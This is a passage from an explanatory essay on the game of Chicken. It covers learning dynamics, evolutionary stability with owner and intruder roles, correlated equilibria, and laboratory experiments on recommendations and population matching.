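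The argument does not apply to two cases that looked more favourable to mixing. In a single population, a surplus of Hawks is also a surplus among the opponents, so the matrix's only entry is −9 instead of zero. Players who move towards a smoothed best reply are pulled away from their current mix, whatever it is, which adds −1 to each diagonal entry. This pull allows very imprecise logit players, with precision below about 0.46, to keep mixing.

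### Players who know only their own payoffs

The argument so far assumes that players move towards higher payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) does not need this assumption. A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on that player's own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Nearly every rule that economists consider natural is uncoupled, since people can see what others do more easily than why they do it. The paper proves that no smooth uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to equilibrium in every game, even within a small family of games that each have only one equilibrium.

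Chicken has three equilibria, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but the main step of the proof does. Suppose that Column's prize rises from 12 to 12.3. In the mixed equilibrium, Column's probability of Hawk stays at 2/3, because it depends on Row's payoffs, while Row's rises to 68.3 percent. A rule that leads to this equilibrium must come to rest there, so Row's part of the rule must stop at 68.3 percent when Column plays Hawk with probability 2/3. But Row's rule cannot depend on Column's prize, so it must stop at the same point in the original game too.

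Changing Column's prize moves the stopping point, so Row must be willing to stay at any probability near 2/3 whenever Column plays exactly 2/3. The same holds for Column with the roles exchanged. The diagonal of the matrix is therefore zero again, and the stopping point can only be a saddle point or, to a first approximation, a point that the players circle. In Chicken, circling would require one player to move towards lower payoffs.

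One of the two games in the original proof has three players in a circle, each of whom wants to choose differently from the next. In its only equilibrium, all three choose between their two options with equal probability. The three eigenvalues at this equilibrium sum to zero. They cannot all be imaginary unless one is zero, which Hart and Mas-Colell rule out, so at least one has a positive real part and the players move away from the equilibrium.

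This result suggests that the odd response to a bigger prize is more than an algebraic curiosity. A player's equilibrium mix depends on the opponent's payoffs, but an uncoupled learner knows only their own.

If players know one another's strategies and their own payoffs, and choose rationally, their strategies form an equilibrium. Uncoupled learners use the same information, but it is not enough to lead them to equilibrium in general. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules do converge to the set of equilibria in certain families of games, including two-player potential games such as Chicken. In Chicken, this usually means a pure equilibrium. Other rules stay close to equilibrium most of the time but repeatedly leave it. Still others converge to correlated equilibria, in which players act on private recommendations that each finds it best to follow. Half in jest, Hart and Mas-Colell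 propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", which says that some coordination must enter through either the equilibrium concept or the learning process.

### Learning without regret

Computer scientists usually judge a learning rule by regret. A player's regret is what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual choices, minus what the player did earn. A no-regret rule makes the average regret per round shrink to zero over time, even against an opponent who is trying to cause regret. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) surveys learning rules for software that sets prices and places bids.

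Fictitious play from equal beliefs fails this test. In its repeating pattern, the opponent plays Hawk in two of every three rounds, so a player who always chose Hawk or always chose Dove would have averaged 5 points a round. Each player actually averages 3, so the average regret stays at 2 points however long they play.

Exponential weights is one rule that passes this test. A player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, and the odds of choosing Hawk grow exponentially with Hawk's total minus the other action's total. In continuous time, this rule gives the replicator dynamic. If x and y now stand for the two players' probabilities of choosing Hawk, the players therefore move apart just as two populations do.

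The rule belongs to a family called follow the regularized leader. Rules in this family choose the mix that would have earned the most so far, after a penalty for putting too much weight on a few actions, and they differ in the form of the penalty. Emmanouil-Vasileios Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues showed in 2020 that only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under these rules, whatever the penalty. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) starts from this result.

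The guarantees for no-regret rules are also about averages. Bichler and colleagues note that the players' joint record of play converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of play where no player would gain by committing in advance to one action. This set includes all three equilibria of Chicken and many other patterns, but not the lockstep of fictitious play.

A player can also have no regret without having done well. At Hawk-Dove, Column earns 3 in every round and has no regret, because playing Hawk would have earned 0 against a Row who always plays Hawk. The regret calculation holds Row's choices fixed, so it ignores the possibility that Row would have backed down after a few crashes.

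### A test for mixed equilibria

Asymptotic stability may be too strict a requirement. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies is not asymptotically stable either, yet players who adjust smoothly can stay near it. A weaker condition proposed by So and Ma, uniform stability, distinguishes such equilibria from those that players cannot stay near even with smooth adjustment.

They assume that players move in some direction that improves their payoffs, but not necessarily in the steepest direction or at the same speed. With two actions each, Row moves at *a* times the slope of Row's payoff and Column at *b* times the slope of Column's, where *a* and *b* are any positive numbers. An equilibrium is uniformly stable if all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary for every *a* and *b*. No stricter condition is possible because the trace is zero. The equilibrium is locally uniformly stable if the same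 condition holds at all nearby strategies.

In Chicken the eigenvalues are ±9√(*ab*). These are real, so one kind of deviation from the equilibrium always grows. In matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1, the equilibrium meets the stability condition because the eigenvalues are imaginary, ±4*i*√(*ab*).

So and Ma's main theorem is that a locally uniformly stable mixed equilibrium must be strategically Pareto optimal nearby, meaning that no small joint change would raise every player's strategic payoff. A player's strategic payoff is what the player earns minus what the player would have earned against the same opponents by staying at the equilibrium mix. This difference is the part of the payoff that the player can influence.

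Near the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, Row's strategic payoff is u × (6 − 9y), which equals −9uv. Column's is v × (6 − 9x), also −9uv, and the potential function changes by the same amount. If one player moves towards Hawk and the other towards Dove, u and v have opposite signs and both strategic payoffs rise above zero. The equilibrium is therefore not strategically Pareto optimal, and by the theorem it cannot be locally uniformly stable. In matching pennies, by contrast, the strategic payoffs are 4uv and −4uv, so one player can gain only if the other loses.

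The word "strategic" matters here because most of a player's payoff in Chicken depends on the opponent. The full payoffs near the equilibrium are 5 − 12v − 9uv for Row and 5 − 12u − 9uv for Column. Changes of 10 percentage points give the following results.

| Change in probability of Hawk | Row earns | Column earns | Strategic payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row up, Column down | 6.29 | 3.89 | +0.09 |
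| Both down | 6.11 | 6.11 | −0.09 |
| Both up | 3.71 | 3.71 | −0.09 |

For both players' actual payoffs to rise above those at the mixed equilibrium, both must yield more often. Learning instead moves them along the first line, where Column loses more than a point overall while gaining 0.09 on the part that Column controls. So and Ma compare their result to the invisible hand, which is fair for the equilibria that pass the test, with the same qualification about strategic payoffs. They leave open whether players following some uncoupled rules move away from a bad equilibrium in a way that benefits everybody. Payoff-seeking players in Chicken do not, because the deviation that grows always makes one of them worse off.

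The condition also predicts what happens when, in each round, both players move a fraction η of the way from their current mix to the smoothed best reply. In Chicken with logit choices at precision 1, if the players deviate from equilibrium in opposite directions, the deviation is multiplied by about 1 + 1.13η each round, so it grows however small η is.

In matching pennies, small steps do work. Each step combines a pull towards the equilibrium with a sideways movement, and shrinking the step size η reduces the harm from the sideways movement faster than it reduces the pull. The players converge if η is below 2/17 (about 12 percent) at precision 4, but it has to be below 2 percent at precision 10. More precise players end up closer to the Nash equilibrium but have to learn more slowly. So and Ma prove that a locally uniformly stable equilibrium can always be approached this way, with an error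 that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

They mention drivers of limited rationality who meet at a traffic stop and play chicken as an example of people who might learn this way. The instability applies to such drivers only if those on one road always meet those on the other, not if they all form a single population.

### Rules with memory

A player who remembers more than the current mix can do better than these results suggest. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) give each player internal quantities that store information about past payoffs. For instance, a player might compare the latest payoffs with a running average to forecast future payoffs, then respond to that forecast. Such rules are still uncoupled, but the zero-trace argument no longer applies because the internal quantities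 add diagonal entries that need not be zero.

Toonsi and Shamma prove that for any mixed equilibrium that uses all actions and meets a mild regularity condition, some uncoupled rule with memory makes it locally stable. The same rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. Chicken's mixed equilibrium meets the condition. So Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result depends both on the players not knowing each other's payoffs and on their having no memory beyond their current strategies.

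But no rule of this kind stabilises the mixed equilibrium of every game. Toonsi and Shamma describe pairs of four-player games that have the same payoff matrices but match players with different opponents. Any rule that stabilises the mixed equilibrium of one game fails in the other. The rule therefore has to suit the game, which an uncoupled player does not fully know.

For Chicken there is a more serious difficulty, which concerns the kind of memory required. Suppose that each player's memory is stable, so that it settles down when payoffs do, and that it changes nothing once payoffs are constant. Could the gap between the players then fail to grow? Without memory, u′ = −2v and v′ = −2u under the replicator dynamic, so a gap that grows at rate s must satisfy s² = 4. Memory multiplies each player's response by a factor that depends on s:

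s² = 4 × (Row's factor) × (Column's factor).

When s is close to zero, payoffs hardly change and both factors are close to 1, so the right side is larger. When s is very large, the left side is larger because the factors stay bounded. The two sides are therefore equal at some value of s in between, and the gap can grow at that rate. This argument fails only if a factor becomes infinite in between, which requires memory that grows without bound on its own.

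Toonsi and Shamma reach the same conclusion with a theorem from control theory. In a two-player game with two actions each, stable memory cannot stabilise the mixed equilibrium if the effects of the players' deviations on each other have a positive product. In Chicken each effect is −2, so the product is 4. They also state the result for "identical" games, in which both players have the same payoff matrix when each is written from that player's own side. Chicken meets this condition even though the players receive different payoffs at Hawk-Dove. In matching pennies the product is negative, and stable memory is enough to stabilise the mixed equilibrium.

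In one of Toonsi and Shamma's examples, two players, one of them with unstable memory, learn the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game. The same pair of learning rules also stabilises the mixed equilibrium of the running example against small disturbances. But against an opponent who always yields, the player with unstable memory ends up always yielding too, and gets 9 points instead of 15. Against an opponent who always stands firm, the same player ends up crashing every time. The player learns the worst reply in both cases, whereas Toonsi and Shamma would like a natural learning rule to find the best reply when its surroundings settle down. It is hard to see why anybody would adopt this rule except to stabilise the mixed equilibrium.

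Memory of past actions can produce a different kind of mixing. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated a game of Chicken between standard learning programs and loss-averse ones representing people. Without memory, most pairs settled on pure strategies. When they could condition on the last two rounds, many yielded about 80 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in the mixed equilibrium. Under two of the three versions of loss aversion, pairs of learners still earned close to 0 on average. Players mixing independently at 60 percent would each have lost an average of 1.6 points a round to crashes, so the learners were probably coordinating a good deal.

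## Roles and shared signals

Two players who meet repeatedly can use their shared history to coordinate. Strangers have no such history, but both may see a cue before they choose, such as which of them arrived first or which road has the green light. The cue can replace randomizing even if it doesn't affect anyone's payoffs.

### Owners and intruders

The theory of contests in which animals can tell their roles apart goes back to *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976). Suppose that every contest over a territory is between an owner, which is already there, and an intruder, which has just arrived. Every animal is the owner in half of its contests, and the payoffs of the running example apply to both roles. The population ignores roles and plays Hawk with probability 2/3. Then a few animals appear that follow the rule "Hawk if owner, Dove if intruder", which biologists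 call the bourgeois strategy.

| Average payoff to | against a mixer | against a bourgeois animal |
|---|---|---|
| a mixer | 5 | 7 |
| a bourgeois animal | 5 | 9 |

Every strategy earns an average of 5 against a mixer. Two bourgeois animals never crash, because the intruder always yields, so each gets 15 as owner and 3 as intruder. A mixer who meets a bourgeois animal averages 13 as owner, when its opponent always plays Dove, and 1 as intruder, when its opponent always plays Hawk. Bourgeois animals can therefore spread in a population of mixers, because they do as well as mixers do against mixers and better against bourgeois animals. If one animal in a hundred is bourgeois, bourgeois animals average 5.04 and mixers 5.02.

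This does not contradict the proof that the mixed strategy is an ESS in one population, because that proof covers only newcomers that play Hawk with a fixed probability. A bourgeois animal plays Hawk in half its contests. Animals that tossed a coin to decide would average 6.75 against each other, less than the 7 a mixer would earn against them. Bourgeois animals instead choose by role, so when two of them meet, one plays Hawk and the other plays Dove.

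Once everybody follows the rule, all alternatives do worse. Against a bourgeois population that earns 9, an animal that always plays Hawk averages 7.5, a mixer 7 and one that always plays Dove 6. Parker and Rubenstein point out in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that such a convention is an ESS only if fighting is damaging enough. In the running example, the fight cost must exceed the value of the prize. If it were lower, an intruder would do better to attack even an owner who was certain to fight back.

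The cue does not have to be perfectly reliable. Suppose that each animal independently mistakes its role one time in ten. An animal that thinks it is the intruder then meets a Hawk 82 percent of the time, and one that thinks it is the owner meets a Hawk 18 percent of the time. Hawk and Dove do equally well when the opponent plays Hawk 2/3 of the time, so an apparent intruder should still yield and an apparent owner should still play Hawk. Crashes happen in 9 percent of contests, and the average payoff is 8.19. The convention fails only when animals mistake their roles more than about 21 percent of the time, because an apparent intruder then meets a Hawk less than 2/3 of the time and does better by not yielding.

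### Why roles rule out mixing

The success of the bourgeois rule is one case of a general theorem. Selten showed in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (working paper 1978, journal article 1980) that no mixed strategy can be an ESS if opponents always have different roles.

Geritz (2011) gives a short proof in a set of lecture notes. Suppose that in a population at an ESS, intruders have a second strategy that earns them as much as the one they use. A newcomer plays this second strategy as an intruder and copies the residents as an owner. Against residents, it earns what they earn against each other, so the second ESS condition requires residents to do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other. But an intruder always faces an owner, and newcomers behave like residents when they own a territory. Residents and newcomers therefore do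 equally well against newcomers, which violates the condition, so no player at an ESS can have more than one best reply in either role. A player who mixes always has more than one, so every ESS consists of pure actions.

In the running example, if residents mix in both roles while newcomers mix as owners and always play Hawk as intruders, both average 3 points against a newcomer, with 1 as owner and 5 as intruder. Without roles, a resident earned 1 against a pure Hawk and another Hawk earned 0, and this difference drove extra Hawks out. Aggressive intruders have no such disadvantage, because two intruders never meet. Their aggression instead lowers the owners' payoffs, and the owners respond by yielding more often.

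A single population with roles therefore behaves like two separate populations, and the mixed equilibrium is again a saddle point. The theorem does not cover contests between animals in the same role, such as two that reach an empty patch at the same moment, so that neither is the owner. An ESS can then have owners play Hawk, intruders play Dove and animals that arrive together play Hawk with probability 2/3.

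### Why owners usually win

Nothing in the model favours owners. The reverse rule, "Dove if owner, Hawk if intruder", also gives its followers an average of 9, and a bourgeois animal among them earns only 4.5. When both rules are present, the more common one does better and takes over. Yet according to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, the reverse rule is almost nonexistent in nature. Because the game is symmetric, any explanation has to rely on a real difference between owners and intruders, such as a difference in how much they value the property.

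A small difference of this sort can decide which convention emerges from mixing. Suppose that the prize is worth 12.1 to owners and 12 to intruders, and that both still play Hawk with probability 2/3. Hawk now earns owners 0.05 more than Dove. More owners fight, which gives intruders a reason to yield, and the population moves to the bourgeois rule. A population that already follows the reverse rule is much harder to shift. An owner who is certain that the intruder will play Hawk gains by fighting only if the prize is worth more than 18, the cost of a fight. The reverse rule may also be rare because each winner becomes an owner and has to give way to the next arrival, which makes winning worth less.

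The best-known test of the bourgeois rule used the speckled wood butterfly. Males perch in pools of sunlight on the forest floor, watch for passing females and meet rival males in short aerial contests. Holding a sunspot helps a male mate. When Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, let virgin females choose between two males in a large enclosure with one sunspot, the resident male got about twice as many matings, mainly because males tended to discover females flying through the sunlight.

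In an experiment published in 1978, Nick Davies netted males that owned sunspots and released each one after another male had moved in. The new owner won every time (reviewed in Leimar and McNamara 2023, *Game theory in biology*). The displaced male had been the owner only a short time before, so the result suggested that the males were following an arbitrary convention rather than testing each other's strength.

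Later work did not confirm that residency alone decides contests between male butterflies over sunspots. In field observations, an owner that returned to its sunspot and found another male there typically recaptured it after an aerial contest. An experiment in a large outdoor cage found that a male that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer and was more likely to win. Kemp and Wiklund, in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded that the butterflies do not use residency as an arbitrary cue. Leimar and McNamara think that in many species owners win mainly because they fight better or value winning more.

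*Bourgeois behavior and freeloading in the colonial orb web spider Parawixia bistriata* reports that when a spider that had started a web bounced the silk at an approaching rival, the rival left without a fight in 93 percent of cases. The bourgeois rule predicts this, but a spider that has begun to build may also have more to lose than one that has not, so peaceful retreat alone does not show that the spiders follow an arbitrary convention. Such differences do not make the mixed equilibrium stable again, since Selten's theorem also holds when the two roles have different payoffs, but they make it doubtful that animals often settle contests by a cue unrelated to strength or value.

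### Private recommendations

Both contestants can tell from ownership exactly who should yield. In 1974, Robert Aumann showed that players can sometimes do better with less informative signals. Forges and Ray describe one of his examples in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (2024). A device picks A, B or C with equal probability. The first player learns only whether it picked A, and the second only whether it picked C. The game has three actions per player, but the four corner cells of its table form a game of Chicken, which Aumann later used by itself in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987).

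| | Column plays Dove | Column plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Dove** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row plays Hawk** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs suit the purpose better than the running example, where every outcome except a crash gives the players a total of 18. There, no signal can improve on a coin toss between Hawk-Dove and Dove-Hawk, which gives each player 9 on average. With these payoffs, two Doves get a total of 12, while a Hawk and a Dove get only 9. Compared with playing Dove, playing Hawk earns 1 more against a Dove and 2 less against a Hawk, so in the mixed equilibrium each player chooses Hawk with probability 1/3 and earns 14/3, or about 4.67. A public coin toss between the pure equilibria gives each player only 4.5 because, although it prevents crashes, it also prevents both players from choosing Dove.

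A correlated equilibrium is a rule for sending players private recommendations that each does best to follow if the others follow theirs. Suppose a mediator picks Dove-Dove, Hawk-Dove or Dove-Hawk with probability 1/3 each and tells each player only their own action.

- A player who hears "Hawk" knows that the other has heard "Dove". Obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6.
- A player who hears "Dove" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard "Hawk" or "Dove". Obeying earns (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average, and disobeying earns (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5.

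Both recommendations are therefore worth following. Each player averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, more than in the mixed equilibrium or with the coin toss.

The mediator can raise the average payoff slightly by recommending Dove-Dove more often. If Dove-Dove has probability p and the other two outcomes are equally likely, each player's average payoff is 4.5 + 1.5p. But as p rises, a player who hears "Dove" has more reason to expect the other to yield, and so is more tempted to play Hawk. For that player, the probability that the other has heard "Hawk" is (1 − p)/(1 + p). Following the recommendation is worthwhile only if this is at least 1/3, the probability of Hawk in the mixed equilibrium. The largest p allowed is therefore 1/2, which gives each player an average of 5.25.

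| Way of playing | Both Dove | One Hawk, one Dove | Both Hawk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between pure equilibria | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Three outcomes, equally likely | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Best symmetric recommendation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25 |

The improvement depends on each player seeing only their own recommendation. A player told "Dove" obeys because the other may have been told "Hawk". If both could see that the mediator had picked Dove-Dove, each would expect the other to yield and would switch to Hawk, and they would crash. When both players can see the whole recommendation, they will follow it only if it is a Nash equilibrium, so the highest equal expected payoff they can get in this game is 4.67, from the mixed equilibrium. A public traffic light works because it always signals one driver to go and the other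 to stop, which is a Nash equilibrium.

The mixed equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, the special case in which one player's signal carries no information about the other's. Aumann argued that rational players have no reason to be in that special case. His theorem assumes that the players started from the same beliefs before receiving their private information, and that it is common knowledge that they all maximize expected payoff given what they know. Their pattern of play must then be a correlated equilibrium, even if there is no mediator and nobody randomizes, with the probabilities describing what the players do not know about each other.

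The theorem relies heavily on the assumption of common initial beliefs. Aumann shows that without it, both players can expect payoffs arbitrarily close to the highest in the game. In Chicken, each could be nearly certain that the other will yield, and so expect to get almost 7. Both would then play Hawk. The theorem also does not determine which correlated equilibrium to expect, and there are many more of these than Nash equilibria.

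Recommendations and animal roles are closely related. In *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria*, Shmida and Peleg prove that, when roles do not affect payoffs, the patterns of behaviour that can be evolutionarily stable are exactly the correlated equilibria that treat the players alike and in which disobeying always lowers a player's payoff. The bourgeois rule corresponds to the coin toss, with order of arrival replacing the coin. The signal with three equally likely outcomes also qualifies, so a suitable set of roles could in principle support it. The signal with an expected payoff of 5.25 does not qualify, because a player who hears "Dove" is indifferent between obeying and disobeying, but signals with slightly lower expected payoffs do. The mixed equilibrium is excluded for the same reason, in agreement with Selten's theorem.

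### What people do with recommendations

A correlated equilibrium gives players a reason to obey only if they expect others to obey. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested this in a Chicken game with payoffs of 3 each for a crash, 39 each for mutual yielding, and 48 and 9 when a Hawk met a Dove. Their device recommended Hawk-Dove and Dove-Hawk with probability 0.375 each and Dove-Dove with probability 0.25. If everybody obeyed, each subject would average 31.125 points, compared with 21 in the mixed equilibrium. (Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, give 20.4, but the payoffs they print imply 21.)

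Subjects followed about 80 percent of the recommendations in the baseline treatment. They earned well above the mixed-equilibrium payoff, though less than they would have if everyone had obeyed. In other treatments, subjects played against robots that always obeyed, and the device then produced the intended equilibrium. It did so even when another person received the robot's earnings, so subjects probably had not disobeyed out of concern for an opponent's payoff. Cason and Sharma concluded that subjects facing other people did not know what those people expected and would do.

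The incentives in this test were weak. The device was the best symmetric one for its game, so a subject who received a Dove recommendation would have earned 21 on average from either action, even against an opponent who was certain to obey. This indifference cannot fully explain the disobedience, because it also applied when the opponent was a robot. But it meant that a little doubt about whether the opponent would obey made one action better than the other.

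Following the advice raised everyone's payoff in that experiment, so subjects might have followed any advice they expected to earn them more money. Duffy and Feltovich separated the two motives by comparing four devices. They used a game that pays each player 0 for a crash and 7 for mutual yielding. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 9 and the Dove gets 3. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses Hawk with probability 2/5 and earns 5.4 on average.

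| Device | Both Hawk | One Hawk, one Dove | Both Dove | Payoff if all obey | Correlated equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nash" | 0 | 100% | 0 | 6 | yes |
| "Good" | 0 | 67% | 33% | 6.33 | yes |
| "Bad" | 20% | 80% | 0 | 4.8 | yes |
| "Very good" | 0 | 20% | 80% | 6.8 | no |

The "bad" device sometimes recommends a crash and never recommends mutual yielding, so obedience leaves both players worse off than in the mixed equilibrium. Yet each recommendation is worth following if the other player obeys. When a player is told to play Hawk, there is a one-third chance that the other has been told the same, so the player expects 6 from Hawk and 5.67 from Dove. Obeying the "very good" device would leave both players better off than in the mixed equilibrium, but a player told to play Dove would gain by playing Hawk instead, because there is an eight-ninths chance that the other has also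 been told to play Dove.

The experiment had 192 subjects in 16 sessions, with four sessions for each device. In each session, 12 people played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing anonymous opponents. The instructions gave the device's probabilities and explained that following its recommendations was optional, and a quiz checked that subjects had understood this. One round from each half determined their earnings, at a dollar a point.

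| Device | Hawk recommendations followed | Dove recommendations followed | Crashes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 73.5% | 73.2% | 14.0% | 5.44 |
| "Nash" | 56.7% | 77.7% | 11.3% | 5.65 |
| "Bad" | 47.7% | 63.1% | 19.2% | 5.18 |
| "Very good" | 51.1% | 60.8% | 16.9% | 5.35 |
| None | – | – | 15.9% | 5.39 |

Subjects who ignored the device and played the mixed equilibrium would have followed 40 percent of Hawk recommendations and 60 percent of Dove recommendations. Subjects followed recommendations clearly more often than this only with the "good" and "Nash" devices. With the "very good" device, they learned to ignore the advice, and in the last five rounds they followed 23 percent of Hawk recommendations and 54 percent of Dove recommendations. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only if the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium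 and improve on the payoffs of the available Nash equilibria.

The rates in the table help explain why subjects kept following the recommendations of some devices and not others. Hawk is the better action when the opponent plays Hawk less than 40 percent of the time. With the "good" device, given how often others obeyed, a subject faced a Hawk about 27 percent of the time after a Hawk recommendation and 50 percent after a Dove recommendation, so both recommendations were worth following even though a quarter of opponents' choices went against the advice. With the "very good" device, the opponent played Hawk about 40 percent of the time after either recommendation. The subjects had in effect returned to the mixed equilibrium, where following the advice made no difference to their expected payoffs.

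The "bad" device fell between these cases. After a Hawk recommendation, the chance of facing a Hawk was again about 40 percent, so obeying gained almost nothing. After a Dove recommendation, it was 48 percent, and yielding was still slightly better. Subjects were more likely to follow recommendations if doing so had worked better for them than disobeying in earlier rounds, but past success explained little of the variation in their choices.

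Average payoffs rose modestly, from 5.39 without recommendations to 5.65 with the "Nash" device, and the differences between the four devices were not statistically significant. With only four sessions per device, the tests could detect only large effects. The "Nash" device produced the highest actual payoff, even though another device had the highest possible payoff among the three correlated equilibria, perhaps because subjects using the simpler "Nash" device knew exactly what the other player had been advised to do. A referee suggested that simplicity might also explain some of the differences in obedience. Under the "good" and "Nash" devices, the probabilities a player assigns to the other's recommendation are 0, one half or 1, while the other two devices require reasoning with thirds or ninths.

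A later Chicken experiment by Bone and colleagues (2024), which Forges and Ray review, gave players equal incentives to follow Hawk and Dove recommendations. Each player received 2 for a crash and 14 for mutual yielding, while a Hawk facing a Dove received 17 and the Dove 11. With a private device that used three equally likely outcomes, obeying either recommendation gained a player 3 points on average if the other player obeyed. Subjects followed 75 percent of Dove recommendations and 65 percent of Hawk recommendations. These rates need the same correction for chance, because players in the game's mixed equilibrium choose Dove three quarters of the time. People who ignored the device and played that equilibrium would also have followed 75 percent of Dove recommendations, but only 25 percent of Hawk recommendations. Relative to that baseline, the advice changed behaviour mainly when it recommended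 Hawk, so the higher rate for Dove recommendations does not by itself show a preference for caution.

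## Laboratory tests

When subjects receive no recommendations, theory predicts that they will settle near the mixed equilibrium if they all belong to one population, and move away from it if row and column players form separate populations. Oprea and colleagues tested both predictions on the same people, using the payoffs from the running example. Their results are the clearest evidence that how players are matched can alone decide which equilibrium emerges. Earlier experiments, with short series of rounds, mostly found weaker separation between the two populations.

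### The same people in one group and in two

The experiment had eight sessions at the University of California, Santa Cruz, each with 12 undergraduates except one, which had 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods. The computer gave every subject a random action at the start of a period, and subjects could then switch between Hawk and Dove at any time. The screen labelled the actions A and B and showed the payoff table, the opponents' average choice and the subject's current earnings. Subjects earned the average payoff against all their opponents, who were the other 11 subjects in the one-population treatment and the six members of the other group in the two-population treatment.

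Four sessions began with one-population matching and four with two-population matching, and each switched once to the other, after the tenth period. The instructions described both kinds, but nobody told the subjects which was in use, and the screen gave no obvious clue. The payoff table and group membership stayed the same throughout. Subjects therefore could not agree to behave differently in the two halves, and any difference had to come from their reactions to the payoffs they saw.

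| At the end of a period | One population: theory | One population: observed | Two populations: theory | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hawks | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap between the groups | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Efficiency | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Efficiency is the subjects' total payoff as a share of the highest possible total. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everybody earns the same, and 0.33 when half the subjects earn 15 and the other half 3. The theoretical gap in the one-population treatment isn't zero because chance makes one group of six more hawkish than the other, even though the division into groups has no effect on payoffs.

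With one population, the share of Hawks reached two thirds within a few seconds and stayed close to that level. Hawk and Dove then earned almost the same, and at any moment only about 60 percent of subjects were using the better action, not much more than if they had chosen by coin toss. With two populations, the difference in payoff between Hawk and Dove grew as the groups' shares of Hawks moved apart, and the proportion of subjects using the better action rose to about 80 percent.

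But the separation was incomplete. The estimates in the table imply that about 88 percent of the more hawkish group and 28 percent of the more dovish group were playing Hawk when a period ended. At those shares, members of the hawkish group would lose about 3.5 points by playing Dove, while members of the dovish group would lose only 1.9 by playing Hawk. Oprea and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why the dovish groups stayed further from the pure equilibrium.

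Errors in subjects' choices could make partial separation a resting point. With logit choices at a precision of 0.54, two populations would settle at about 87 and 27 percent Hawks. But the same precision implies only 59 percent Hawks in a single population, well below the share observed. The gap between the two groups was also still widening when the two-minute periods ended, so the periods were probably too short for full separation.

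Hawk play rose at the start of the periods in both treatments. Because the starting actions were random, about half the subjects began as Hawks. With two populations, the theory predicts that this share will first rise towards two thirds. It less easily explains why the rise was sharpest in the later two-population periods, when subjects had already seen one group give way several times. Oprea and colleagues think that subjects may have been conducting a vendetta, playing Hawk at their own expense to hurt the other group or make it back down. After 10 or 15 seconds, the share of Hawks began to fall as predicted.

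### Which group gave way

The random starting actions also allowed a test of what determines which pure equilibrium the groups approach. A start inside one of the two traps, with one group above two thirds Hawks and the other below, should determine it. The replicator dynamic makes the stronger prediction that any initial lead in the share of Hawks is enough.

In each session, nine of the two-population periods followed another two-population period, for a total of 72. The groups ended in one of the two traps in 71 of these and came close in the other. In 58 of the 72, one group started with more Hawks than the other.

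| Random start | Favours the same group as last period's outcome | Favours the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a trap | outcome repeated in 17 of 19 periods | outcome repeated in 9 of 20 |
| Outside the traps | outcome repeated in 6 of 8 | outcome repeated in 10 of 11 |

The previous outcome was overturned about half the time when a period started in the opposite trap, but in only one of 11 periods when the start merely gave the other group more Hawks. These results fit the argument about traps better than they fit the replicator dynamic's prediction, though the samples are small.

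Earlier play also affected the outcome. In the 2010 version of the paper, a lead of 10 percentage points in the random starting actions added about 3.6 points to a group's final lead, while a 10-point final lead in the previous period added about 6. Differences in how aggressive the groups' members were may explain part of this effect of the previous period, but the groups' previous shares had no significant effect in the one-population periods. More probably, subjects whose group had given way expected the same to happen again. A convention therefore developed over the ten two-population periods of a session, so they are not fully independent tests.

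### What short series of rounds can hide

Before software allowed continuous play, subjects in these experiments all chose at the same time, learned the result and chose again. Friedman (1996), in *Equilibrium in evolutionary games*, reported 26 such sessions, covering several games and conditions, in runs of 10 to 16 rounds of the same game. According to Oprea and colleagues, play in one-population Hawk-Dove came within two players of the mixed equilibrium in almost seven eighths of cases, but within one player in less than a third. With two populations, play stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81 percent of cases and came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14 percent.

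Although the two-population result appears to contradict the theory, a margin of two players is wide in a small group. In a group of six, where the mixed equilibrium has four Hawks, the margin covers everything from two Hawks to six. Play can also take a long time to move away from an unstable equilibrium. If the gap between two groups grows by 10 percent each round, a gap of 5 percentage points reaches only 13 points after 10 rounds, which is less than one player in a group of six. It reaches 23 points after 16 rounds and passes 50 only after 25.

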